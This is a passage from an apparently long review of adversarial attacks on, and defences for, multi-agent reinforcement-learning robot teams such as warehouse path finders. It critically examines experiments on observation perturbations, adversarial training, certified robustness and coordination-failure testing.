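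In the Align attack, the attacker trains a network to predict each robot's observation from those of its teammates. Accurate predictions mean that the robots' views agree. The attacker then changes the observations, within a set limit, to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The attack needed only 1,000 recorded steps, and 100,000 steps made it no stronger.

The Hadamard attack adds a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses to each robot's input, regardless of what the robot observes. Any two robots' patterns match in half of the places and differ in the rest. With four numbers per observation and a limit of 0.1, one robot's pattern might be (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1), a second's (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and a third's (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1).

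Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks, including a simulated warehouse in which four robots fetch shelves. Both attacks lowered the warehouse team's reward. When the robots saw only the cells next to them, the Hadamard attack did more damage than Align, because the small views made it hard to learn to predict one robot's view from another's. In several StarCraft battles, the Hadamard patterns did little better than random noise.

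The researchers also measured delay, which matters for robots with deadlines. They used two tasks in which agents collected food on an 8-by-8 grid. One used the ordinary rules, and the other required all the agents to surround the food at the same time. The table gives the increase in episode length under the Align attack.

| Largest change to any number | Ordinary task | All agents needed at once |
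|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 21% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 52% | 104% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 189% |
| 0.50 | 193% | 227% |

The delay was longer and the team's reward fell further at every limit in tasks that needed every agent to act together. These results support the idea that conflicting views damage coordination, although such tasks also suffer more from any single agent's mistake.

### How small changes add up

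Ahmed gave his attacker more access, in a simpler setting. Four robots with a shared policy had 64 steps to reach their goals on POGEMA maps of 8 by 8 cells, about a tenth of which were obstacles. Each robot received POGEMA's usual three grids, but these covered only 5 by 5 cells, so each observation had 75 entries, each 0 or 1.

The attacker could alter every entry of every robot's observation at every step by at most ε (the perturbation budget). At ε = 0.20, a mark of 1 could drop to 0.8 and an empty entry could rise to 0.2. The attack was white-box, so the attacker calculated the changes from the network under test.

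A simple linear example shows how such faint marks can change a robot's move. Suppose the network scores going forward 2 points higher than waiting, and let wᵢ be the amount by which this gap grows if entry i rises by 1. To narrow the gap, the attacker lowers each entry whose wᵢ is positive and raises each entry whose wᵢ is negative. The gap shrinks by ε for every unit of |wᵢ|, so the robot waits if

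ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₅|) > 2.

If the 75 magnitudes average 0.16, they sum to 12. A budget of 0.10 narrows the gap by 1.2, which is too little to change the move, but a budget of 0.20 narrows it by 2.4, which is enough. Altering one typical entry by 0.20 would narrow the gap by only 0.032.

Ahmed's attacker has less freedom than this. It must keep altered entries between 0 and 1, so it can only lower a mark of 1 and only raise an empty entry. The sum should therefore include only the entries that the attacker can move in the harmful direction. If these make up half of the total, the sum is 6, and the robot changes its move only when ε is above 0.33.

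A real network is not linear, so its slopes vary with the input. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, ignores this. It calculates the slopes once, for the true observation, and moves every entry by the full budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ),

where the loss ℓ is larger the less probable the robot's original action becomes.

The multi-step attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random change within the budget and takes K smaller steps, recalculating the slopes each time. Ahmed used ten steps of 2ε/K. At ε = 0.20, each step is 0.04, so ten steps can move an entry from one end of its permitted range to the other. In the linear example, both attacks end with the same change, but with a real network, the multi-step attack usually finds a more harmful one.

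### Training against altered observations

Ahmed trained his plain policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. He then developed Adv-PPO, a training method that starts from the plain policy and keeps its network design.

Adv-PPO replaces about 30% of the observations in each training batch with attacked ones, using a budget of 0.15. It calculates these attacks from a frozen copy of the plain policy. In early experiments, Ahmed calculated them from the policy being trained, which soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

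A second addition comes from state-adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 for single agents. It penalises the policy if an altered observation would greatly change its action probabilities:

R = E[ max KL( π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o + δ) ) ],

where E is the average over the observations o that the robots meet, and the maximum is over every change δ within the budget. Suppose a robot would go forward with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1. If the worst change makes these 0.6 and 0.4, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 0.23. If it makes them 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is only about 0.01, so training favours a network that reacts in the second way. This penalty is zero at first and grows after the first 5% of training, so that the robots can begin by learning the task.

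Ahmed cites a proof by Zhang and colleagues that this divergence limits how much an attack can reduce a policy's expected reward. But the proof is for a single agent, and Ahmed approximates the worst change with five gradient steps, so the training does not guarantee how well his team will perform.

A penalty that takes less compute compares the action probabilities before and after a random change of up to 0.08 to each entry of the observation. It discourages sharp reactions to ordinary noise as well as to attacks.

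Finally, Ahmed tests the policy under attack throughout training and keeps the version that does best. When he instead chose the version that succeeded most often without an attack, it was usually an early one that was easier to disrupt. The tests use different maps from the final evaluation but the same two gradient attacks, so the chosen version may withstand these attacks better than unfamiliar ones.

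### Adding a smoothing term

Ahmed's second method continues training from the best Adv-PPO policy and adds a term based on randomised smoothing. A smoothed policy makes many copies of an observation, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common action. If this action wins with probability p, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed choice. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.92, the certified radius R is about 0.14.

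R limits the Euclidean size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each entry. Changing one entry by 0.14 gives a size of 0.14, and so does changing four entries by 0.07 each.

The new term, called MACER after the method it comes from, pushes the network towards a larger radius. For each observation, training makes four noisy copies and compares the share that favours the robot's usual action with the share that favours the runner-up. If the lead is too small, training adds a penalty. It adds none where the noisy copies already favour a different action, because doing so made training unstable.

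The term needs a small weight because a network can satisfy it by becoming completely certain of every action, which stops it from exploring. Ahmed used a weight of 0.05 and increased the reward for exploration. At weights of 0.30 or more, exploration collapsed within a few rounds of training.

### What the results show

Ahmed tested each policy in 21 attacked settings. Ten used one of two gradient attacks, each at five budgets, and the other eleven used random noise or missing data. Success rates are the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

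| Training | No attack | Mean of attacked settings | Worst attacked setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with smoothing term | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 0.141 |
| Smoothing added after plain training | 59.2 | 65.0 | 8.3 | 0.183 |
| Smoothing added after Adv-PPO | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 | 0.207 |

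Each attacked setting had 30 episodes with four robots, or 120 robots in all. In the worst setting, 3 of the 120 reached their goals with the plain policy and 71 with Adv-PPO, a difference far too large to be chance. Without an attack, the difference between 95.8% and 96.7% is a single robot, so the defences reduce success on these maps very little, if at all.

The 77.5% figure is the average of three repetitions of the final training stage, which gave 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. All three beat Adv-PPO, but they started from the same Adv-PPO policy, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if the whole process were repeated.

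The smoothing term may not account for all of the 18-point gain in the worst setting. The final stage also gave the policy more training, a higher share of attacked observations (40% instead of 30%) and more reward for exploration. Ahmed reports no run with these changes but without the smoothing term. The average gain over the attacked settings was 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9).

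These success rates also count individual robots, not whole teams. If 77.5% of robots arrive, a full team of four might arrive in anywhere from 10% to 77.5% of episodes, depending on how often the failures fall in the same episodes. A warehouse that needs every robot to finish would need to know the team success rate.

Rounding might be a much simpler defence against the gradient attacks. True observations contain only zeros and ones, so a robot could round each entry to the nearer of the two before using it. This would undo any change smaller than 0.5, including those at the budgets of 0.20 and 0.30. Ahmed ruled out such processing and defended the policy through training alone. Rounding would not help if the attacker could alter the numbers afterwards, or if a sensor reported an obstacle that wasn't there. But a false obstacle changes an entry by 1, far beyond a budget of 0.20. In Ahmed's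 tests, only the random noise and missing data could include errors that large, and those errors were not chosen to do the most harm.

### Why the multi-step attack is not a worst case

Ahmed attributes the plain policy's 2.5% success rate to the one-step attack at a budget of 0.20. He also ran the seemingly stronger multi-step attack from five random starting points and reported the lowest of the five success rates.

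| Training | Multi-step attack, ε = 0.20 | Multi-step attack, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO with smoothing term | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The plain policy still succeeded 72.5% of the time under the multi-step attack at a budget of 0.20, because the attack missed far more harmful changes. It could have made every change the one-step attack made at the same budget, so a true worst-case search would have cut success to about 2.5% or lower. The multi-step results at this budget also make the defences look less useful than they are, since the best policy beats the plain one by only 10 points.

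Ahmed doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possible reason is that both attacks try to make each robot abandon its usual action, but the team fails only if its robots don't reach their goals. The one-step attack always alters the same observation in the same way, so a robot that gets stuck may repeat its mistake until time runs out. The multi-step attack starts at random and may cause a different mistake each time, which could free the robot. Skrynnik and colleagues' robots often got stuck even without an attacker, and they did much better when they sometimes waited at random.

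In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of gradient attacks on single agents. These attacks account for only the current step, so they may miss a series of small disturbances that leads to a large loss later. An attacker on a grid could leave a robot undisturbed in open space and mislead it only at the entrance to a corridor. Lin and colleagues' two-step method could learn this timing because it trains on the team's total reward, but Ahmed did not test such an attack.

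The 59.2% and 77.5% therefore describe only the worst of the 21 settings, and the 77.5% is an average over three training runs. The five-start attack at a budget of 0.30 already brought the policy with the smoothing term to 75.8%, slightly below that average, and Ahmed acknowledges that stronger attacks may lower his figures.

### One robot's error or everyone's

Ahmed attributes the plain policy's failure to a chain reaction in which one robot makes a wrong move and blocks a neighbour until the whole team jams. His experiments cannot distinguish this from simpler failures, because the attacker misleads all four robots at every step. Success would also fall if each robot wandered on its own without blocking another. In the one attacked episode Ahmed illustrates, the robots with the plain policy move erratically and only one reaches its goal.

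A direct test would be to alter one robot's observations in a team of four and count how many of the other three still reach their goals. Repeating the same episodes with that robot standing still would show whether a misled robot does more harm than a broken one. Misleading a robot that is alone on the map would show how much of the failure occurs without teammates.

One set of parameters covers the whole team, but this attacker still needs access to each robot's input, which is much harder to get for a whole fleet than for one robot.

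### What the certified radius covers

The certified radius is far too small to cover the observation attacks in these tests. A change of 0.20 to all 75 observation entries has a Euclidean size of 0.20 × √75, or about 1.73. The smoothed version of Ahmed's best policy has a mean certified radius of about 0.14, roughly a twelfth of that. Spread evenly, a change of 0.14 alters each entry by about 0.016.

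More training could not have closed this gap in Ahmed's test. He estimated each radius from 500 noisy copies with σ = 0.10. Even if all 500 had led to the same action, the standard calculation would give a radius of only about 0.22. A radius of 1.73 would require noise of about 0.8 per entry, at which a robot could hardly tell a marked cell from an empty one.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed policy, which Ahmed does not recommend. When he added the noise and voting to any of his policies, success without an attack fell to about 65%. The policy he recommends runs the network once on each observation. He uses the radius only to compare how steadily the networks respond to noise.

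The radius can be misleading because it measures only whether an action stays the same. A robot that always waits would have the largest possible radius but never reach its goal. The policies in the last two rows of the results table had the largest radii, but they reached fewer than 60% of their goals even without an attack.

Ahmed produced the last of these policies by using the finished Adv-PPO policy as a teacher. A second network, the student, learned from situations the teacher had encountered and was meant to give stable outputs under noise. It reached nearly perfect accuracy in training, but its success rate without an attack was 57.5%, compared with the teacher's 96.7%.

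Ahmed's explanation is that the student's small mistakes took it into situations the teacher had never met. If a student departed from the teacher's choice at only 2% of steps, it would do so at least once in 73% of 64-step runs. It might then face an arrangement of robots it had not trained on, make another mistake and drift further away. The high training accuracy fits this explanation, since the student had learned to act well in the teacher's situations. When Ahmed instead applied the smoothing term during reinforcement learning, the network trained on the situations its own actions led to, and success without an attack stayed at 95.0%.

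### Larger path finders

Ahmed's results come from a small network and four robots, and he says he has not checked whether they hold for larger maps or teams. Other learned path finders already control far larger teams. MAPF-GPT learned to find paths by imitating a central planner. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) ran an improved version with 1,048,576 agents on a map of 2048 by 2048 cells without obstacles, filling a quarter of the cells. Each agent's goal was at most 64 cells away. Most agents reached their goals, but a few got stuck.

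There seems to be no published attack on MAPF-GPT or its successors. *DHC-R*, which evaluates and tries to strengthen a learned path finder called Distributed Heuristic Communication, notes that researchers often do not test such methods in adversarial conditions.

Ahmed's attack would not transfer directly to the improved MAPF-GPT, which turns each observation into tokens (symbols from a fixed list). An attacker could not raise an entry by 0.20, and would have to swap one symbol for another or falsify the data before the conversion, for example by shifting a neighbour's recorded position one cell to the side. MAPF-GPT's agents do not exchange messages, so false messages cannot mislead them. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) adds local communication to this kind of model to improve cooperation, and an attacker could then try to falsify the messages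 as well.

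## What changes when the target is a team, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who attack robot teams often suggest that a team is more fragile than a robot working alone. Ahmed, for example, argues that when all the robots run one network, "the same wrong action is selected everywhere". There are good reasons to expect a team to be either easier or harder to attack than a single robot, and experiments have rarely compared them on equal terms.

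### Why a team may be easier to attack

A team gives an attacker more places to get in. If each of 50 robots independently has a 2% chance of carrying an exploitable flaw, there is a 64% chance that at least one robot has such a flaw.

The attacker can also pick the robots whose failure would do the most damage. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents two ways to choose them, a greedy method and one based on reinforcement learning. In one set of tests, the attacker had varying degrees of control over half of the agents in teams of 50 to 144. Both methods generally did more damage than baselines with the same number of compromised agents and the same degree of control. The learned method beat the greedy one when the attacker had less control, which the researchers say is because it accounts better for how the compromised agents' actions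 combine.

Robots that share a policy have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who learns to mislead one can try the same method on the rest. Ahmed's claim goes further, but robots that share a network still see different surroundings, so they won't necessarily all make the same mistake at once. In his tests, the attacker calculated a separate change for each robot.

Errors can also spread through blocked paths. In the corridor example, one robot's failure to reverse held up three others. Trust between teammates lets false information spread in a similar way. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish robot did so much harm with its false messages because its teammates had learned to rely on honest ones.

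### Why a team may be harder to attack

Redundancy helps when one robot can do another's job. If a search team loses a robot, for example, the others can cover its area. Path finding offers less redundancy, because each robot has its own goal and no other robot will reach it unless the operator reassigns the task.

Teammates also provide independent views of the same floor, which a lone robot lacks. A team can check a robot's reported position against what its neighbours see, or outvote a few false messages. Both defences need enough uncompromised robots in the right places.

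Some teams can make up for a disrupted member. The StarCraft units that Lee and colleagues trained against interaction-breaking attacks learned to step in for teammates in danger. This depended on how much information the attacks hid during training, since hiding too little barely disturbed the team and hiding too much kept it from learning a good policy. Lee and colleagues' earlier work on Wolfpack found a similar pattern with the number of agents attacked. On the eight-marine map, training with too few follow-up victims left the team less robust, and learning deteriorated with four.

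An attacker may also have to do more to disrupt the whole team. Peng and colleagues found that several neutral agents working together did more damage than one on each map they tried. They warn that using too many could give the attack away.

### One error in a hundred

The more robots a team has, the more likely it is that at least one of them makes an error. If a robot makes 64 decisions on the way to its goal, and each independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, it makes no errors with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. Four such robots make 256 decisions, and the probability that they make no errors is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%.

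This does not mean that the team fails 92% of the time. A wrong step in open space may delay a robot by two moves, while the same step at the entrance to a corridor may stop the whole team. The table shows how much the result depends on the effect of each error.

| Effect of errors | Lone robot arrives | Average share of four robots that arrive | All four arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error stops the robot that makes it | 53% | 53% | 8% |
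| Every error blocks the whole team | 53% | 8% | 8% |
| One error in ten stops the robot that makes it | 94% | 94% | 77% |
| One error in ten blocks the whole team | 94% | 77% | 77% |

If errors stop only the robot that makes them, each robot does as well as it would alone, and the team's success rate is lower only because all four robots must arrive. A team is more fragile in a stronger sense when one robot's error also lowers the others' chances of arriving, as in the second and fourth rows. Teammates that can clear blockages reduce this effect. If they cleared nine out of ten blockages, the second row's 8% would rise to 77%.

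Ahmed's robots also worked in teams of four and had 64 steps, but without an attack, most of their errors were probably harmless. The longest direct route across an empty 8-by-8 grid is 14 moves, so a robot could waste 50 steps and still arrive.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for robots with a shared policy. If all four robots always made errors at the same steps, the chance of a run without errors would rise from 8% to 53%, but redundancy would no longer help. Suppose a job needed only one of the four robots to arrive, and every error stopped the robot that made it. Robots with independent errors would succeed 95% of the time, while robots that made errors at the same steps would succeed only 53% of the time.

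The 1% figure is even less useful when there is an attacker, because random errors can happen anywhere, but an attacker who can cause only one error will try to cause it at the corridor.

### Robustness and resilience

The table treats a blocked team as lost, though some teams can recover once the disturbance stops. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured recovery separately. (Li also led the work on Adversarial Minority Influence.) They define robustness as the total reward a team can expect while a disturbance u is acting on it:

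J_robust = E_u[ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start s₀, disturbance u active ) ].

Resilience is the reward the team can expect after the disturbance has ended, starting from the state s_u in which it left them:

J_resilient = E_u[ E( later rewards | start s_u, no disturbance ) ].

A path-finding team is robust if its robots reach their goals while an attacker alters their observations. It is resilient if the robots can get unstuck after the attacker stops. The two robots stuck in the corridor would not be resilient, since they would keep making the same choices even with accurate observations.

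The researchers give examples from a drone simulator. In one task, two drones had to hover at separate goals. They could not hold their positions while their observations contained harmful noise, but they recovered when it stopped. In another, two drones still reached their shared goal when the obstacles became larger and more numerous. When they started from an unfamiliar position close to the goal, however, they accelerated too fast and overshot it. (The paper's appendix gives these two cases each other's headings.)

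The study covered 18 tasks in four environments: pairs of robot hands handling objects, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. The tests ran in simulators built to match real robots, roads and grids, though Li and colleagues call the environments real-world. They trained teams with three learning algorithms and changed one training setting at a time, which gave 34 versions. With 27 test conditions, 18 tasks and five random seeds, this came to 82,620 experiments and about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

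One of the test conditions had no disturbance. The other 26 measured robustness and resilience under 13 disturbances:

- Six altered observations, using random noise, a gradient attack or a learned attack. Each method had one version that altered every agent's observations slightly and one that altered a single agent's observations more.
- Six altered actions, using random actions, the worst action at each step or a learned harmful policy, again with an all-agent and a one-agent version.
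- One changed the environment, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity, and counted the worst of 50 runs.

### What carried over

Teams that cooperated well without disturbances also tended to do well under mild ones. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage, so developers cannot rely on good performance under normal conditions to protect a team from a strong attack.

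A team's robustness to one kind of disturbance was a poor predictor of its robustness to another. When Li and colleagues compared the trained teams' scores under each pair of disturbances, the scores agreed much less across the three kinds (observations, actions and environment) than within each kind. Teams trained with MADDPG withstood altered actions better, while those trained with MAPPO and a related algorithm, HAPPO, did better with altered observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training.

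They also conclude that robustness does not carry over between attacks on one agent and attacks on all. This matters because an operator might test a fleet with slight noise on every robot and assume it could cope with one badly misled robot. The evidence for this is weaker. The statistical test seems to use 144 correlations, but twelve disturbances form only 66 different pairs, so the researchers may have counted pairs more than once. The test also shows that the correlations were lower, but not that they were zero. However, Li and colleagues point to the same problem in an earlier defence, M3DDPG, where agents trained to withstand small disturbances to everyone failed when a large one hit a single agent.

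The study also tested the idea that shared policies spread weaknesses. On average, sharing one network made teams worse at cooperating, withstanding disturbances and recovering. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable because it is based on the assumption that all agents behave the same way. But many of their agents had different jobs, and a single network may have been unable to learn them all. In a further analysis of the best settings for each task, sharing helped agents with the same role, such as those in the traffic tasks. Most path-finding robots also have the same role, so the study gives little reason to expect that separate networks would protect them.

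Training settings had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35% and resilience by 60%, though the researchers chose those settings using the same kinds of disturbance as in their reported results. A comparison between a lone robot and a team could therefore be misleading if the two had different training settings.

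### Failures without an attacker

Robots can also get in each other's way when nobody is attacking. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a coordination failure as one that happens because the agents' choices are incompatible, even though each agent takes the action it rates best. They note that most earlier tests of cooperative teams altered the agents' observations or actions, which would not reveal such failures.

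Their method, DisQ, looks for disagreement between the agents' estimates of how well things will go. Many learned agents rate each possible action by its expected total reward, known as a Q-value. Let Mᵢ(s) be the highest rating that agent i gives to any of its actions in state s. Agents that earn a shared reward should have similar values of M, so the method adds up the differences between every pair:

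D(s) = Σ_{i<j} |Mᵢ(s) − Mⱼ(s)|.

If three agents' expected rewards are 40, 42 and 47, the pairwise differences are 2, 7 and 5, and D is their sum, 14. The state has a Q-value gap if D is above a threshold. Gross and colleagues usually ran 25 ordinary episodes and set the threshold so that D would exceed it in about 10% of starting states.

The method then checks possible starting states and runs tests only from those with a gap. Each check runs every agent's network once and needs no simulation, so a developer can discard unpromising tests with little computation. The candidate states can be chosen at random or by a genetic algorithm, which combines and slightly alters the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards.

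Gross and colleagues used four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to visit. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals him. For each environment, they trained one team whose agents shared a network and another whose agents each had their own.

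Each testing method was allowed 1,000 episodes per run and was run 25 times. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing. The table gives the percentage of executed episodes that failed.

| Environment and networks | Random | Random with gap | Genetic | Genetic with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
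| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread (2 agents), shared | 5.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Simple Spread (2 agents), separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread (3 agents), shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Simple Spread (3 agents), separate | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Coin Collector, shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
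| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

The gap was most useful in Speaker Listener. With separate networks, the genetic method using the gap found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. In two-agent Simple Spread, rewards also tended to be lower when the gap was larger.

The advantage over genetic testing alone is less clear. The tests covered 16 combinations of environment, team size and network type, including the larger Simple Spread teams. Adding the gap raised the failure rate in 12 of them for random testing but in only 8 for genetic testing. The method's main benefit may therefore be saving simulation time.

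### Where the gap does not help

In Knight Wizard Zombies, the gap made almost no difference. The agents' starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward, compared with 7.0% in two-agent Simple Spread, so no method that selects starting positions could have achieved much.

The method also works only if the agents' estimates are accurate. In two-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, random testing with the gap found fewer failures than plain random testing after 10 million training steps (2.7% against 5.0%). After 100 million steps, it found more (7.7%). The method's effect shrank as the researchers replaced the shared reward with individual penalties for collisions.

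Many failures never produced a gap. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes for each of four teams and checked when D first exceeded the threshold in each failed episode.

| Team | Gap at the start | Gap only later | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread (2 agents), shared | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Simple Spread (2 agents), separate | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |
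| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |

In the corridor example, two robots about to enter from opposite ends may both expect to reach their goals quickly. Their estimates agree, so there is no gap, but their plans are incompatible. Conversely, a robot that sees a blockage may expect a lower reward than a teammate that cannot see it, even though their next moves are compatible.

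The method would need changes before it could test many path-finding teams. PPO, the algorithm Ahmed used, learns action probabilities instead of a rating for each action. Path-finding robots may also earn rewards for reaching their own goals, in which case a robot one step from its goal should have a higher expected reward than one across the map.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

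Ordinary failures may be much more common than attacks, so a jammed team is not good evidence of an attack. Suppose 4% of a fleet's runs fail without interference, one run in 1,000 is under attack, and every attack succeeds. An attacker then causes only about one failure in 41.

A low reward does not show what caused it either. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate a coordination failure from one agent's poor choices. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of the failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. Collisions were therefore a warning sign, but more than half of the failed episodes had none.

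An operator could try using the Q-value gap as an alarm while the robots move. In the same task with separate networks, a gap appeared at some step in 81.8% of failed episodes but also in 37.6% of the others. Since failures were rare, only about 12% of these alarms would have come from episodes that failed. With a shared network, which most learned path finders use, a gap appeared in 26.2% of failed episodes and 25.2% of the others, so the alarm would have been almost useless.

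Gross and colleagues did not test the gap under attack. Altering one robot's observations might create a gap by changing that robot's estimate, but altering every robot's observations might shift all the estimates together and leave no gap.

Replaying the run in simulation would be more informative. With a trusted record of where the robots were, the operator can start from a point before the trouble began and give the robots accurate observations. If the team jams again, it could have failed without an attacker. If it gets through, the operator has a reason to compare the recorded observations and messages with what the robots should have received. Starting the replay too late could hide an attack that pushed the robots into a position they could not escape and then stopped. Replaying with accurate observations would also not rule out an outsider who misled the robots by moving near them.

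### Counting the attacker's effort

To test whether a team is more vulnerable than a lone robot, researchers have to give the attacker equal resources in both cases, so they first need to decide what counts as equal. In the study by Li and colleagues, the attacker could change an observation by at most 0.2 when targeting one agent, and each agent's observation by at most 0.1 when targeting all of them. With two drones, the total is 0.2 either way. In the largest power grid, which has 38 agents, the total for attacking all of them is 3.8, or 19 times the one-agent limit. The attacks on actions are also hard to compare, because the main text gives the one-agent attacks a strength of 0.2, but the appendix describes the learned one as controlling the agent completely.

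Attacks with equal total budgets may also differ in how easy they are to detect. *SAJA* (2025) divides an attack between observations and actions. With a budget of 0.03 for each, it did about as much damage as an attack on actions alone with a budget of 0.08. The combined attack used a smaller total, and its largest single change was less than half the size, so it should be harder to notice. But it may be more work for an attacker who has to break into both the sensors and the motors.

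*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the number of compromised agents and the size of the changes. Its agents controlled the joints of a simulated running body and had to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. Going from one compromised agent to three generally raised this cost more than small increases in the size of the changes did, while the reward stayed fairly steady. This suggests that the number of compromised agents matters, but with the same size limit for each agent, compromising three also gives the attacker three times as much access.

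The table summarises how far these and earlier experiments go towards a fair comparison.

| Experiment | Comparison | Was the effort equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One agent altered more, or all agents altered less | Only for teams of two, if effort means the sum of the changes |
| *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | One or several compromised agents | No, more agents meant more access |
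| Peng and colleagues | One or several neutral agents | No, the attacker used more agents |
| Chen and colleagues | One chosen victim at each step, or random changes to everyone | No, both the method and the size of the changes differed |
| *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Different choices of the same number of agents | Yes, but every target was a team |
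| *SAJA* | Different divisions of a budget between observations and actions | For some settings, but not between one agent and several |

None of these experiments, and none of Ahmed's, attacks the same policy first in a robot working alone and then in a team.

Such a comparison could keep the effort equal by allowing the attacker 64 altered observations in each test, with changes of the same size. The attacker would use all 64 on a lone robot, then all 64 on one member of a team of four, and then 16 on each member. If the attack on all four members did less damage than the attack on one, the team would have coped better with several brief errors than with a single persistent error.
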